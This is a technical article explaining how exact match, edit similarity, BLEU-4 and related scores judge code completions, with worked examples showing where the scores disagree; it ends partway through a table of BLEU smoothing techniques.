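# Edit similarity, BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR for judging code completions, and where they disagree with exact match

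## How a code completion is compared with a reference

Code completion is a feature of programming editors that suggests what code might come next as a developer types. The developer either accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. Suggestions range from a single name to a block of several lines. Older tools relied on rules and type information and worked best for one name at a time. Most current tools use a large language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of existing code to continue a text. The code that the model suggests at the cursor is called the *completion*.

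Running the code would be the natural way to test a completion, but a completion usually sits inside a large project. Alizadeh, Saurabh and Castor (2026), in *Green AI*, ran tests on a benchmark of small, self-contained programs. They did not run tests on their other benchmark because they would have had to resolve every project's dependencies and build complete software systems. So researchers mostly compare text. They hide a piece of code that a developer has already written, let a model fill the gap, and compare the result with the hidden piece, which is called the *reference* or *ground truth*.

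Exact match (EM) gives credit only when the completion and the reference are the same. Four other common scores give partial credit. Edit similarity (ES) is based on the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other. BLEU-4 counts the short runs of words and symbols that the texts share, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence that appears in both in the same order. METEOR matches single words and symbols, then subtracts a penalty if the matches are scattered. Researchers designed BLEU and METEOR for machine translation and ROUGE for summarisation, not for code. The five scores can differ on whether a completion is good, partly because of how researchers prepare the two texts.

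### Cutting a piece out of a file

*Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes each test case as the code before the gap, the code after it, the hidden text, and the other files in the project. In left-to-right completion, the model receives only the code before the gap. In fill-in-the-middle completion, it also receives the code after the gap. Alizadeh and colleagues consider fill-in-the-middle closer to everyday editing because developers often insert code into existing files.

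The researcher also has to decide where in the code the completion should start. *Enriching Source Code with Contextual Data for Code Completion Models* (van Dam, Izadi and van Deursen, 2022) uses 704 projects in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with optional type labels. The researchers picked 40% of the non-empty lines at random and placed a marker in front of one word or symbol in each. Everything to the left of the marker became the model's input, and the rest of the line became the reference. *Language Models for Code Completion* (Izadi, Katzy and colleagues, 2024) uses one set of cuts at random spaces and another at "trigger points", places such as the word `return` or an opening bracket where an editor would request a completion automatically. In both sets, the researchers hid the rest of the line.

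These procedures can leave very little to predict. Lu and colleagues note that in RepoEval, a widely used benchmark of completions drawn from real projects, the target line can be just an opening brace. They built another benchmark, StmtEval, in which each target is a complete statement, even if it runs over several lines. They cut the statements at random positions to imitate a developer partway through typing.

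In live use, no code has been hidden to serve as the reference, so it has to come from what the developer does next. Izadi and colleagues released Code4Me, an extension for two popular code editors, and collected completions from 1,203 users between June 2022 and July 2023. Their reference was the line as it stood 30 seconds after the extension offered a completion, which gave developers time to correct a flawed proposal. But the reference can still depend on the completion. If a developer accepts a wrong line and doesn't change it within 30 seconds, the wrong line becomes the reference. Offline tests avoid this problem, but the code around the gap is finished, whereas a developer at work is surrounded by half-written code.

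### One line and five attempts at it

Suppose a function adds up the prices in a shopping cart, and the hidden line inside its loop is `total += item.price`. The five possible completions below show how the scores differ.

| Candidate | Text | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | `total += item.price` | 19 |
| Unspaced copy | `total+=item.price` | 17 |
| Wrong operator | `total -= item.price` | 19 |
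| Equivalent rewrite | `total = total + item.price` | 26 |
| Cut short | `total += item` | 13 |

The unspaced copy runs exactly as the reference does. The wrong operator subtracts each price instead of adding it, so the program runs but produces a wrong total. The rewrite gives the same result as the reference if the values are numbers, but for Python lists, `+=` changes the existing list while the longer form builds a new one. The truncated line tries to add the whole item instead of its price, which in most programs would cause an error or a meaningless value.

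The wrong operator and the truncated line are *near misses*, completions that share most of their text with the reference but are wrong. The unspaced copy and the rewrite are *equivalent completions*, which behave like the reference but are written differently.

### Exact match and the choices inside it

Exact match is 1 if the completion and the reference are the same text and 0 otherwise. Researchers report the percentage of 1s over a test set. The score needs no tuning, and a completion that scores 1 does whatever the developer's own code did. Having a yes-or-no result for each case also makes statistical comparison simple. *CARET* (2026), which presents a method for completing code with context from a whole project, compares that method with another using McNemar's test, which considers only the cases that exactly one of the two methods got right.

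Requiring "the same text" still leaves the researcher several decisions, including where the completion ends. A model can write `total += item.price` and then continue with the next line of the program. If the researcher keeps the extra line, a correct answer counts as a failure. Van Dam and colleagues stopped one of their models at the first line break and trained the other two to end there. *CARET* uses only the first generated line that is not a comment.

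Exact match also depends on how spacing is handled. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (2026) gives a completion a 1 when it is identical to the reference "after whitespace normalization". If that means trimming the ends and shrinking each run of spaces to a single space, a completion that differs from the reference only by leaving out spaces still fails. Deleting every space from both texts would let it pass, but would also equate `return x` with `returnx`, which is a different program. A safer method is to split both texts into words and symbols according to the rules of the programming language and compare the two lists.

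van Dam and colleagues went further than spacing. Before scoring they put the spacing of both texts into a standard form and removed all comments. They also replaced every number with 0 and every piece of quoted text with an empty string, since researchers commonly train models on code in which placeholders stand for such values. As a result, `timeout = 30` and `timeout = 5` count as an exact match. An EM percentage from a study that does this should not be set beside one from a study that compares raw text, even if both tables have a column with the heading "EM".

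Alizadeh and colleagues acknowledge a more basic objection to exact match. Functionally correct code can use different names from the reference, so both EM and ES may look overly strict. They reply that a model with access to the wider project can see its naming patterns and ought to follow them. This is a fair defence for names. If the project's items have a field called `price`, then `item.cost` is wrong. The defence is much weaker for the choice between `total += item.price` and `total = total + item.price`, because many projects contain both forms and the context doesn't show which one the developer typed.

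### Tokens, and who decides where they end

BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR count *tokens*, the units that a program called a tokenizer splits text into. There are three common ways to split code, and they give different results.

A *lexer* applies the grammar of the programming language. It turns each name, operator, bracket and value into one token and normally discards the spaces between them. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) notes that `x+1` always gives three tokens, even with extra spaces. A *subword tokenizer*, which a language model uses to read its input, learns from large amounts of text which strings of characters occur often, and ignores grammar. In an example from the same paper, `.factorial` becomes `.factor` and `ial`, but with a space after the dot it becomes `.` and `factorial`, with the space attached to the front of the word. The third way is to split the code wherever there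 is a space.

The table shows how the reference and its unspaced copy split into tokens. The subword row is an example, because the actual split depends on the model. The symbol ␣ marks a space that belongs to a token.

| Method | `total += item.price` | `total+=item.price` |
|---|---|---|
| Lexer | `total`, `+=`, `item`, `.`, `price` | `total`, `+=`, `item`, `.`, `price` |
| Subword tokenizer (illustration) | `total`, `␣+=`, `␣item`, `.price` | `total`, `+=`, `item`, `.price` |
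| Split on spaces | `total`, `+=`, `item.price` | `total+=item.price` |

A lexer splits both lines into the same five tokens. The subword tokenizer splits each line into four tokens, but two of the four differ because `␣item` and `item` are separate entries in the model's vocabulary. Splitting on spaces gives the lines no tokens in common. A token-based score for the unspaced copy can therefore be perfect or zero depending on the tokenization, which papers often describe only briefly.

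Changing to another model's tokenizer changes the count again. Li and colleagues found that even models from one family often share less than half of their vocabulary, as with Llama 3 and Llama 4. Izadi and colleagues dealt with this by using one tokenizer for all three of their models, that of InCoder, a code model trained on many programming languages. This makes the three models comparable with each other, but not with models scored using a lexer in another study.

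An *n-gram* is a run of *n* consecutive tokens, so a unigram is a single token and a bigram is two adjacent tokens. A lexer splits the reference `total += item.price` into five tokens, which give five unigrams, four bigrams (`total +=`, `+= item`, `item .` and `. price`), three 3-grams and two 4-grams. Short lines have few long n-grams, and a line of three tokens has no 4-grams.

### Precision, recall and the average over many completions

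Once both texts are split into tokens, precision and recall measure their overlap. *Precision* is the share of the completion's tokens that also occur in the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference's tokens that also occur in the completion. If the reference is `return self.name`, with the four tokens `return`, `self`, `.` and `name`, and the model writes `return name`, both of the completion's tokens occur in the reference, so precision is 2/2 = 1. They cover half of the reference, so recall is 2/4 = 0.5. Recall tends to fall when a completion is too short, and precision when it is too long.

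*F1* combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example this gives 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67, while the ordinary average would be 0.75. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values, so a model with perfect precision but poor recall scores lower than it would with an ordinary average.

The score also depends on what goes into the lists. In *Better Call Grep*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report recall and F1 twice, once for all the code's tokens in sequence and once for only its identifiers (the names of variables, functions and classes). They treat the identifiers as a set, so order and repetition make no difference. The identifier score reflects whether the model called the right function, but it doesn't reflect whether the model wrote `+=` or `-=`, since operators are not identifiers.

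The last step is to combine thousands of results into one number. A *sentence-level* score rates each completion separately and then averages the ratings. The name comes from translation research, and in code the "sentence" is usually a line. A *corpus-level* score adds up the counts from all completions and then calculates once. If one completion has two tokens that both match and another has eight tokens of which two match, their precisions are 1 and 0.25, so the sentence-level average is 0.625. Pooling the counts gives 4 matches out of 10 tokens, or 0.4. Sentence-level scoring gives a two-token completion as much weight as a long one, which matters a good deal in code because many completions are very short. Exact match is the same under both methods because it is a share of cases.

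### What researchers report

Most studies of project-wide completion from 2025 and 2026 report EM together with ES. *CrossCodeEval* (2023), a benchmark whose cases require information from other files, had already grouped the two under the heading "code match", and the line-completion dataset of the CodeXGLUE benchmark also uses both. *CARET* treats EM as the main result and ES as secondary. The chunking study reports only EM because the earlier systems it compares all report it. *From Guessing to Placeholding* (2026), which lets a model leave blanks where it is unsure, adds a measure equal to 1 minus ES to estimate the editing left for the user. BLEU appears less often. *In Line with Context* (2026) reports it with EM, ES and an F1 score for identifiers. *SciCodePile* (2026), where the model has to write 256 tokens at a time, drops EM and uses BLEU with CodeBLEU, a variant that also compares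 the code's structure and data flow. *RealEmbedBench* (2026) uses EM for single tokens and CodeBLEU for blocks, because CodeBLEU does not suit very short outputs.

Some researchers now train models on these scores as well as grading with them. Cherniuk, Sushko and colleagues (2025) found in *CoRoVA* that the usual training objective, which rewards a model for predicting each next token, tracked EM and ES only weakly, so they added the sum of EM and ES as a reward. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*, argue that a reward for exact matches alone comes too rarely for a model to learn much from it, so they used a graded reward that combines edit distance with identifier overlap. Replacing this reward with exact match lowered even the model's EM on Python code, from 35.93% to 34.47%, and lowered its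 ES from 71.58% to 67.73%. Removing only the identifier part lowered EM to 34.60%, and removing only the edit-distance part lowered it to 34.30%.

Papers rarely report all five scores together. The main exceptions are two studies from Delft University of Technology, both of which treat each code token as a unigram. Van Dam and colleagues report EM, ES, BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR for completed lines, using tokens defined by JavaScript's official grammar. For single-token completions they report only EM and ES, because the other three do not work on one token. Izadi and colleagues calculated the same five scores for their live data, along with the acceptance rate, the share of proposals that developers accepted. For lack of space, their paper includes only the acceptance rate and ROUGE-L, which they chose because earlier work had found it closer to human judgement. The other four scores are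 in an online supplement. Their tokens come from InCoder's subword tokenizer, so ROUGE-L does not measure quite the same thing in the two studies.

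## Edit similarity: counting character changes

Edit similarity (ES), the score that papers most often report beside exact match, is based on the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Vladimir Levenshtein introduced the idea in a 1966 paper on binary codes. Because the distance works on characters, it needs no tokenizer, so two studies that score the same raw text can't get different distances by tokenizing it differently.

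### Working out a distance by hand

Suppose the reference is `cost` and the model writes `count`. Replacing `u` with `s` and deleting `n` does the job, so the distance is 2. For longer texts the shortest route is harder to spot, and a program finds it by filling in a table. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of the completion and the first j characters of the reference. Three rules give every value:

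- D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, since the only way to reach an empty text is to delete everything, and the only way to leave one is to insert everything.
- If character i of the completion equals character j of the reference, D(i, j) = D(i−1, j−1).
- Otherwise, D(i, j) = 1 + the smallest of D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) and D(i−1, j−1). These stand for a deletion, an insertion and a substitution.

| | empty | c | o | s | t |
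|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **empty** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **c** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **o** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **u** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **n** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **t** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The letters in row `u` and column `s` differ, so that cell's value is 1 plus the smallest of its neighbours above (1), to the left (1) and on the diagonal (0), which gives 1 + 0 = 1. The bottom right cell holds the distance between the full words.

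A distance of 2 means something different for a four-letter word than for a forty-character line, so researchers divide by length:

ES = 1 − Lev / max(length of completion, length of reference)

The distance cannot exceed the length of the longer text, so the result lies between 0 and 1. Hugging Face's *edit sim*, a short Python script, implements this formula and allows the same insertions, deletions and replacements. For `count` and `cost`, ES is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

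In the shopping-cart example from the previous section, the reference `total += item.price` has 19 characters. The wrong-operator candidate, `total -= item.price`, is one substitution away, so its ES is 1 − 1/19, or 0.947. The cut-short candidate lacks the six characters of `.price` and gets 1 − 6/19 = 0.684. The equivalent rewrite, `total = total + item.price`, needs nine edits and has 26 characters, which gives 1 − 9/26 = 0.654. The wrong-operator candidate therefore scores much higher than the equivalent rewrite, even though only the rewrite adds the prices correctly.

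### Why completion research adopted it

ES came into use for code completion in 2020, when tools were moving from single names to whole lines. In *IntelliCode Compose*, Svyatkovskiy, Deng and colleagues (2020) described a Microsoft system that suggested up to a full line of Python, C#, JavaScript or TypeScript. They objected that exact match ignores how close a completion came. In their example, the target was `tf.train.GradientDescentOptimizer()`, and the model suggested `tf.train.AdamOptimizer` with a learning rate as its argument. Both lines create an optimizer, the component that adjusts a neural network during training, so a developer might well accept the suggestion and change the name. They called ES "a critical evaluation metric" because developers are often willing to accept an approximate match and edit it, but they gave no figures on how often this happens. Their best Python model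 reached an average ES of 86.7%, but they did not give the formula for converting edit distances to percentages.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Full-line Code Completion with Neural Language Models*, gave the same reason in the same year. If a suggested line is not quite right, developers want to make as few edits as possible. Their formula, however, divides the distance by the two lengths added together:

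similarity = 1 − Lev / (length of completion + length of reference)

This raises every imperfect score. Two lines of equal length with no character in common have a distance equal to that length, so they still score 0.5. The best model on one of their two Python datasets produced the exact line in 8.93% of cases and had an average edit similarity of 54.03%, which is not far above the 50% minimum for lines of equal length.

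### The ratio in string-matching libraries

Other researchers don't code the distance themselves but call a ready-made function for comparing strings. *SynthCoder* (2025), which presents a model for fill-in-the-middle completion, calculates ES with `fuzz.ratio()` from the Python library FuzzyWuzzy. Functions of this kind compute a different quantity:

ratio = 2M / (length of completion + length of reference)

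M is the number of matching characters. *CoCoNUT* (2025) gives this formula for a related task, comparing the order in which a program runs its lines with the order a model predicts.

Libraries also differ in how they count M. Python's built-in `difflib` module finds the longest unbroken block that both texts contain, then repeats the search in what remains to the left and right of it, as *Do Lexical and Contextual Coreference Resolution Systems Degrade Differently under Mention Noise?* (2026) explains. Another method allows only insertions and deletions, so replacing a character counts as two edits, and M is the length of the longest series of characters that both texts contain in the same order. In the GitHub discussion *Convert edit distance to ratio/similarity*, the developer of the matching library RapidFuzz points out that a commonly used ratio function uses this second method.

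The two ways of counting usually agree, but they differ on `total += item.price` and the unrelated line `print(user.name)`. The longest shared block is `pri`, and only an `e` matches after it, so `difflib` gives M = 4 and a ratio of 8/35 = 0.229. The longest series of characters that appears in the same order in both lines is `i`, `t`, `e`, `.`, `e`, so the insertion-and-deletion method gives M = 5 and a ratio of 0.286.

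Both ways of counting M give the same result for the five shopping-cart candidates. The table compares the ratio with the two formulas based on Levenshtein distance.

| Candidate | Edits | 1 − Lev / max | 2M / sum | 1 − Lev / sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Unspaced copy | 2 | 0.895 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| Wrong operator | 1 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.974 |
| Equivalent rewrite | 9 | 0.654 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
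| Cut short | 6 | 0.684 | 0.813 | 0.813 |

The wrong operator gets 0.947 under both common formulas because the ratio counts a substitution as two edits but divides by roughly twice the length. A missing or extra character counts as only one edit, while the divisor is still the sum of both lengths, so switching from Levenshtein distance to the ratio raises the cut-short line's score by 13 points and the rewrite's by 15. These differences are larger than the improvements that papers report. For example, *Completion by Comprehension* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports raising one model's ES on CrossCodeEval's Python cases from 70.42% to 73.44%.

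The formula printed in a paper may not be the version of edit similarity the researchers ran. *RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the RepoEval benchmark, gives the version that divides by the longer text. *Dataflow-Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Repository-Level Code Completion* (2024) gives the same formula and cites the CodeXGLUE paper for it, although the Hugging Face summary of CodeXGLUE's line-completion dataset names edit similarity without a formula. Zhao and colleagues also print this formula, but they scored their completions with code that earlier researchers had released for CrossCodeEval and RepoEval. If one of those scripts calls a library ratio, the printed formula does not describe the scores from that script.

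Running the script on two of the pairs above shows which formula it uses. If `total += item` scores 0.684 against the full line, the script divides the distance by the longer length. If it scores 0.813, the script uses one of the other two formulas, and the wrong-operator pair distinguishes them. That pair scores 0.947 with the matching ratio and 0.974 with the distance divided by the sum of both lengths.

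### What raises the score and what lowers it

ES is high when a completion is about as long as the reference and spells most things the same way, regardless of what the code means. If the reference is `return max(scores)` and the model writes `return min(scores)`, two of 18 characters differ and ES is 0.889, although the function now returns the lowest score instead of the highest.

Renaming a variable lowers ES even when it doesn't change what the program does. If the reference is the two lines `result = load(path)` and `return result`, a model that calls the variable `data` in both places has written an equally good function. Each `result` takes six edits to become `data`, so the total is 12 edits on 33 characters, and ES is 0.636. The penalty for a different name grows each time the name recurs, and is larger for long names.

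Reordering also takes many edits, because the edits have to rebuild whatever moved. Swapping the arguments in `copy(source, target)` takes ten edits out of 20 characters, so ES falls to 0.5. The same mistake scores higher when the names are shorter: `f(b, a)` in place of `f(a, b)` takes two edits out of seven characters and scores 0.714. *FLAME* (2024), which uses fuzzy matching on category names rather than code, compares "b complex vitamin" with "vitamin b". The distance is 12 and the combined length is 26, which gives a score of 0.538. Normalizing by the longer string's length instead would give 0.294.

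Differences in spacing have little effect on the score of a single line but add up in a block. The unspaced copy of the shopping-cart line is two characters shorter and scores 0.105 lower. If the reference indents ten lines with four spaces and the model uses a single tab, each line needs four edits, one to replace a space with the tab and three to delete the other spaces. Standardising spacing before scoring, as van Dam and colleagues did, avoids this.

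### Why unrelated lines score above zero

Programming language syntax makes different lines share a good deal of text. In Python, `for i in range(10):` counts through ten numbers and `for name in users:` goes through a list of people. The two lines have no variable in common, but both contain `for`, `in`, a colon and the spaces between them.

Turning one line into the other takes 12 edits, and the longer line has 19 characters, so ES is 1 − 12/19 = 0.368. The library ratio uses the ten matching characters and gives 20/37 = 0.541. Dividing the distance by the sum of both lengths gives 1 − 12/37 = 0.676. A model that had learned only that a loop belongs at this point could get any of these scores, depending on the formula. Lines of different kinds have less text in common, and `print(user.name)` scores 0.105 against the shopping-cart line when the distance is divided by the longer length.

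The same effect appears in Svyatkovskiy and colleagues' results. Their simplest baseline, which predicted each token from the two before it, had an average ES of 37.8% but scored only 0.16 on ROUGE-L precision, which compares tokens. In a second comparison, across four programming languages, their weakest model had an ES of 56.3% and a ROUGE-L precision of 0.25. An ES of 40% or 50% therefore doesn't mean that a completion is almost half right, because some of the score comes from brackets, spaces and keywords that nearly any line of code would contain. How much comes from these depends on the language and the formula.

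### One character in a short output

When a completion has the same length as the reference and one character is wrong, ES is 1 − 1/n, where n is the length. On a 100-point scale, the error lowers ES by one point at 100 characters and by four points at 25 characters, which Svyatkovskiy and colleagues found to be the average length of the suggestions their users accepted. Writing `==` instead of `!=` lowers ES by 50 points. Writing `j` instead of `i` lowers it to 0, so ES and exact match give the same score when the completion and reference are both one character long.

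A single wrong character lowers edit similarity (ES) more in a short completion than in a long one, where it is also easier to overlook. Researchers normally average the ES of individual completions, so a two-character completion counts as much as a long one. A model can therefore score lower on a benchmark of short fragments than on one of full statements, even if it makes no more mistakes per character.

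### Measuring the whole output and its best beginning

Models often keep writing past the end of the answer. If a model writes the shopping-cart line perfectly and then adds a second line, `print(total)`, the extra line and the line break before it come to 13 characters. ES drops to 1 − 13/32 = 0.594, lower than for any of the flawed candidates. A low ES can therefore mean either a good answer with too much after it or a bad answer of the right length.

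*Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (Finkler, Janssen and colleagues, IBM Research, 2026) proposes reporting two distances instead. The *full* distance compares the reference with the model's whole output, and the *optimal* distance compares it with whichever beginning of that output is closest. In the Levenshtein table, the full distance is the bottom right cell and the optimal distance is the smallest value in the last column, so reporting both takes almost no extra computing. For the perfect line with the unwanted `print(total)`, the full distance is 13 and the optimal distance is 0.

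They tested models on two private codebases, one in C and C++ and one in Java, and left the distances as edit counts, not divided by length. Comparing the full and optimal distances separates improvements in where the model stops from improvements in the code itself, which ES would blend. After further training on the C and C++ code, an IBM model with eight billion parameters cut its full distance for the bodies of `else` branches from 10,260 to 189, while its optimal distance went from 186 to 189. The training had taught the model where to stop but had not improved the code before that point. For function calls, the optimal distance fell from 84 to 42, so the code itself had moved closer to the reference. On CrossCodeEval's Java cases, the same model's full distance dropped from 3,125 to 30 while its optimal distance stayed at 29. Cutting the output at the first line break would probably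 have achieved much of that drop without any training, since the benchmark asks for a single line.

Finkler and colleagues report that the full distance agreed best with human evaluations, but they give no correlation figure. The untrained models in their tests typically produced thousands of surplus characters, so the finding is good evidence that people dislike overlong suggestions but weaker evidence about which score best ranks completions of sensible length.

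They argue that the alternatives poorly reflect the effort needed to correct a completion. Exact match gives the same zero to a random string and to a completion that is one character short of perfect. Tests that need the code to parse can fail even on a perfect completion, because the code around the cursor is unfinished. They also argue that BLEU gives too little weight to order, even though swapping two arguments can break a call. Levenshtein distance does penalize the swap, but the penalty depends on the length of the names, as the two examples above show.

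They also object that scores confined to a range such as 0 to 1 generally lack the properties of a mathematical metric. One of these is the triangle inequality, which requires that the distance between two texts never exceed the sum of their distances to a third. Levenshtein distance satisfies it, but 1 − ES does not. For example, the strings `ab` and `ba` are each one edit from `aba`, a normalised distance of 1/3, but they are two edits from each other, a normalised distance of 1, which exceeds the sum of 2/3.

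The raw count has no upper limit, so a single output that runs on for 10,000 characters can outweigh a hundred good completions in the average, even though a developer can delete the surplus in one step. Dividing by length limits how much one bad case can affect the average, but it distorts the scores of short outputs.

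## BLEU-4 and the smoothing of very short completions

Papineni et al. introduced BLEU in 2002 to score a whole translated test set against one or more human translations. Code completion researchers often apply it to one line at a time, with a single reference. A line of code can be two or three tokens long, and at that length the score depends heavily on small choices in the scoring program.

### Four precisions and a length penalty

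BLEU-4 needs a precision for each n-gram length from one token to four:

pₙ = matching n-grams / all n-grams in the completion

BLEU *clips* the matches, counting each n-gram at most as often as it occurs in the reference. Suppose the reference is again `total += item.price` and a model writes `item item item item item`. Every token occurs in the reference, so the plain precision is 5/5. The reference contains `item` only once, so the clipped precision is 1/5.

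The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a *brevity penalty* (BP):

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four precisions, so if one precision is 0, the mean is 0, no matter how high the others are.

The brevity penalty lowers the score of completions that are too short, which precision alone does not do. The penalty is 1 when the completion is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise, with c tokens in the completion and r in the reference, it is

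BP = exp(1 − r/c)

Against a five-token reference, the brevity penalty is 0.779 for four tokens, 0.513 for three, 0.223 for two and 0.018 for one. BLEU uses this penalty instead of recall, which is hard to define when several human translations use different words. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) cite earlier work that found the penalty a poor substitute. An overlong completion gets no brevity penalty, but its extra tokens lower the precisions. If a model writes the shopping-cart line correctly and adds `print(total)`, the unigram precision falls from 1 to 5/9.

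The original BLEU is a corpus-level score, so it pools lengths as well as n-gram counts across completions. An overlong completion can offset a short one. If two references have five tokens each and the completions have three and seven, both totals are ten tokens and the brevity penalty is 1, which leaves the score unchanged.

### One wrong operator

The wrong-operator candidate, `total -= item.price`, has five lexer tokens, and only the second is wrong.

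| Length | Matching n-grams | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `total`, `item`, `.`, `price` | 4/5 |
| 2 | `item .`, `. price` | 2/4 |
| 3 | `item . price` | 1/3 |
| 4 | none | 0/2 |

A line of five tokens has only two 4-grams, and both contain the wrong second token, so the 4-gram precision is 0 and BLEU-4 is 0. A completion with nothing in common with the reference would get the same score, although four of the five tokens here are right and the edit similarity is 0.947.

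Unsmoothed BLEU-4 is zero when no 4-gram matches, but this rarely happens for a whole translated document because some sentence in it will have a matching 4-gram. Song and colleagues explain that the score works less well on single sentences with one reference because many counts for runs of three or more words are zero or very low, and these counts have a disproportionate effect on the result. Translation researchers also used to collect several references per sentence, so a system could get credit for different wordings. Completion benchmarks normally have only the line that the developer typed, so a differently worded completion such as `total = total + item.price` has no second reference to match.

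### Fewer than four tokens

A completion with fewer than four tokens contains no 4-grams. If the reference is `self.name` and the model writes exactly that, the 1-gram, 2-gram and 3-gram precisions are 3/3, 2/2 and 1/1, but the 4-gram precision is 0/0, which is undefined. This correct completion therefore has no BLEU-4 score unless the implementation assigns a value to 0/0.

Such cases are common in completion tests because researchers often hide only the end of a line. *An Empirical Analysis of InCoder on the Statement Prediction Task* (van der Heijden, 2022), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, uses files from the 1,000 most popular Python projects and the 1,000 most popular JavaScript projects on GitHub. It takes ten samples per file, each running from a random token to the end of the line. Non-empty lines in these files average ten tokens under InCoder's subword tokenizer.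 A ten-token line has ten possible starting points, and three of them leave fewer than four tokens to predict. A lexer would usually split the same line into fewer tokens. Lu and colleagues found RepoEval targets that consist of a single opening brace, so the reference can be one token long.

### Lin and Och's add-one rule

The usual remedy is *smoothing*, which changes the counts so that one missing n-gram length doesn't reduce the score to zero. The version code researchers use most comes directly from machine translation. Lin and Och (2004) needed scores for single sentences in *ORANGE*, their method for testing metrics without human judges. They mixed human reference translations into a list of up to 1,024 machine translations of the same Chinese sentence and checked how high each metric ranked the human ones.

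The smoothing rule adds 1 to both the number of matches and the total for n-grams of two or more tokens. It does not change the unigram precision, so a completion with no correct token still scores 0. For the completion with the wrong operator, the precisions become 4/5, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3. Their product is 0.08, and its fourth root is 0.532.

The table gives all five shopping-cart candidates, with tokens from a lexer.

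| Candidate | Tokens | Without smoothing | With Lin and Och's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Unspaced copy | 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Wrong operator | 5 | 0 | 0.532 |
| Cut short | 3 | undefined | 0.513 |
| Equivalent rewrite | 7 | 0 | 0.357 |

All three tokens in the cut-short line are correct, so only the brevity penalty lowers its score, to 0.513. The rewrite scores lowest because `=`, `+` and the second `total` don't count as matches (clipping excludes the repeated `total`) and separate the first `total` from the other matching tokens. As with edit similarity, the one candidate that adds the prices correctly but is written differently ranks below both faulty lines.

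The add-one rule raises the scores of short completions more than those of long ones. If the reference is `return total` and the model writes `return count`, the unigram precision is 1/2 and the smoothed bigram precision is (0 + 1)/(1 + 1), also 1/2. Two tokens contain no 3-grams or 4-grams, so the other two precisions are (0 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1. The score is 0.707 with half the tokens wrong, well above the 0.532 for a line with one wrong token out of five. *Suggesting Code Edits in Interactive Machine Learning Notebooks Using Large Language Models* (Jin, Wang and Nie, 2025) uses the same rule for changes to notebook cells. The changed cells in its data have a median length of 191 tokens after the edit, and at that length the added counts barely matter.

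Lin and Och's test also suggests why four tokens became the usual limit. With smoothing, a score based only on single words gave the human translations an average rank of 363, and a score using runs of up to four words gave them an average rank of 237. Six-word runs gave 235, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

### Where the wrong token falls

With one wrong token in a five-token line, exact match is always 0, while smoothed BLEU-4 depends on the position of the error.

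| Wrong token | Example | Matches for n = 1, 2, 3, 4 | Score with Lin and Och's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First or last | `total += item.cost` | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.752 |
| Second or fourth | `total -= item.price` | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 0.532 |
| Third | `total += order.price` | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 0.447 |

In a five-token completion, a wrong token at either end leaves a run of four correct tokens, while one in the middle leaves two runs of two. BLEU-4 is higher when the correct tokens are next to each other, so a wrong token lowers the score most when it has correct tokens on both sides. These differences have little to do with how serious the mistake is. The first example gets the highest of the three scores, even though it crashes if the field `cost` doesn't exist.

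The same pattern applies to changes that leave the program correct. In the previous section's example, a model wrote `data` instead of `result` in `result = load(path)` and `return result`. The variable appears only as the first and last tokens, so everything between them still matches. Smoothed BLEU-4 is 0.719 if the tokenizer ignores the line break, compared with an edit similarity of 0.636. If the variable also appeared in the middle, the BLEU-4 score would be much lower.

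Swapping the arguments of `copy(source, target)` gives a smoothed BLEU-4 of 0.359 and an edit similarity of 0.5. All six tokens match, but only one of the five bigrams does, and no trigram or 4-gram does. The smoothed precisions are 6/6, 2/6, 1/5 and 1/4. BLEU-4 is also 0.359 for `f(b, a)` in place of `f(a, b)`, whereas edit similarity changes with the length of the names. Finkler and colleagues object that BLEU gives too little weight to order. That objection fits BLEU-1, which would give both swapped calls a perfect score, but BLEU-4 penalizes the swap in `copy` more than edit similarity does.

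Long runs of matching words may not be the best guide to meaning. Lin and Och compared BLEU with human ratings of eight translation systems for adequacy (how much of the meaning a translation keeps) and fluency (how natural it sounds). Single-word BLEU correlated with adequacy at 0.86, and BLEU-4 at 0.77. For fluency, the figures were 0.81 and 0.86. Eight systems is a small sample, and the two metrics' confidence intervals overlap for fluency but not for adequacy. The adequacy result is more relevant to code completion, where doing the right thing matters more than matching the developer's style.

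### Other ways to replace a zero

Chen and Cherry (2014) compared Lin and Och's rule with six alternatives, three of them their own, in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*. The table shows the results of applying the paper's equations to the wrong-operator line, with the settings Chen and Cherry chose after testing several values.

| Technique | What it does | Score |
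|---|---|---|
| None | leaves the zero in place | 0 |
| 1 | replaces a match count of 0 with 0.1 | 0.286 |
| 2 | adds 1 to matches and totals from n = 2 (Lin and Och) | 0.532 |
| 3 | replaces the first zero count with 1/2, the next with 1/4 and so on | 0.427 |
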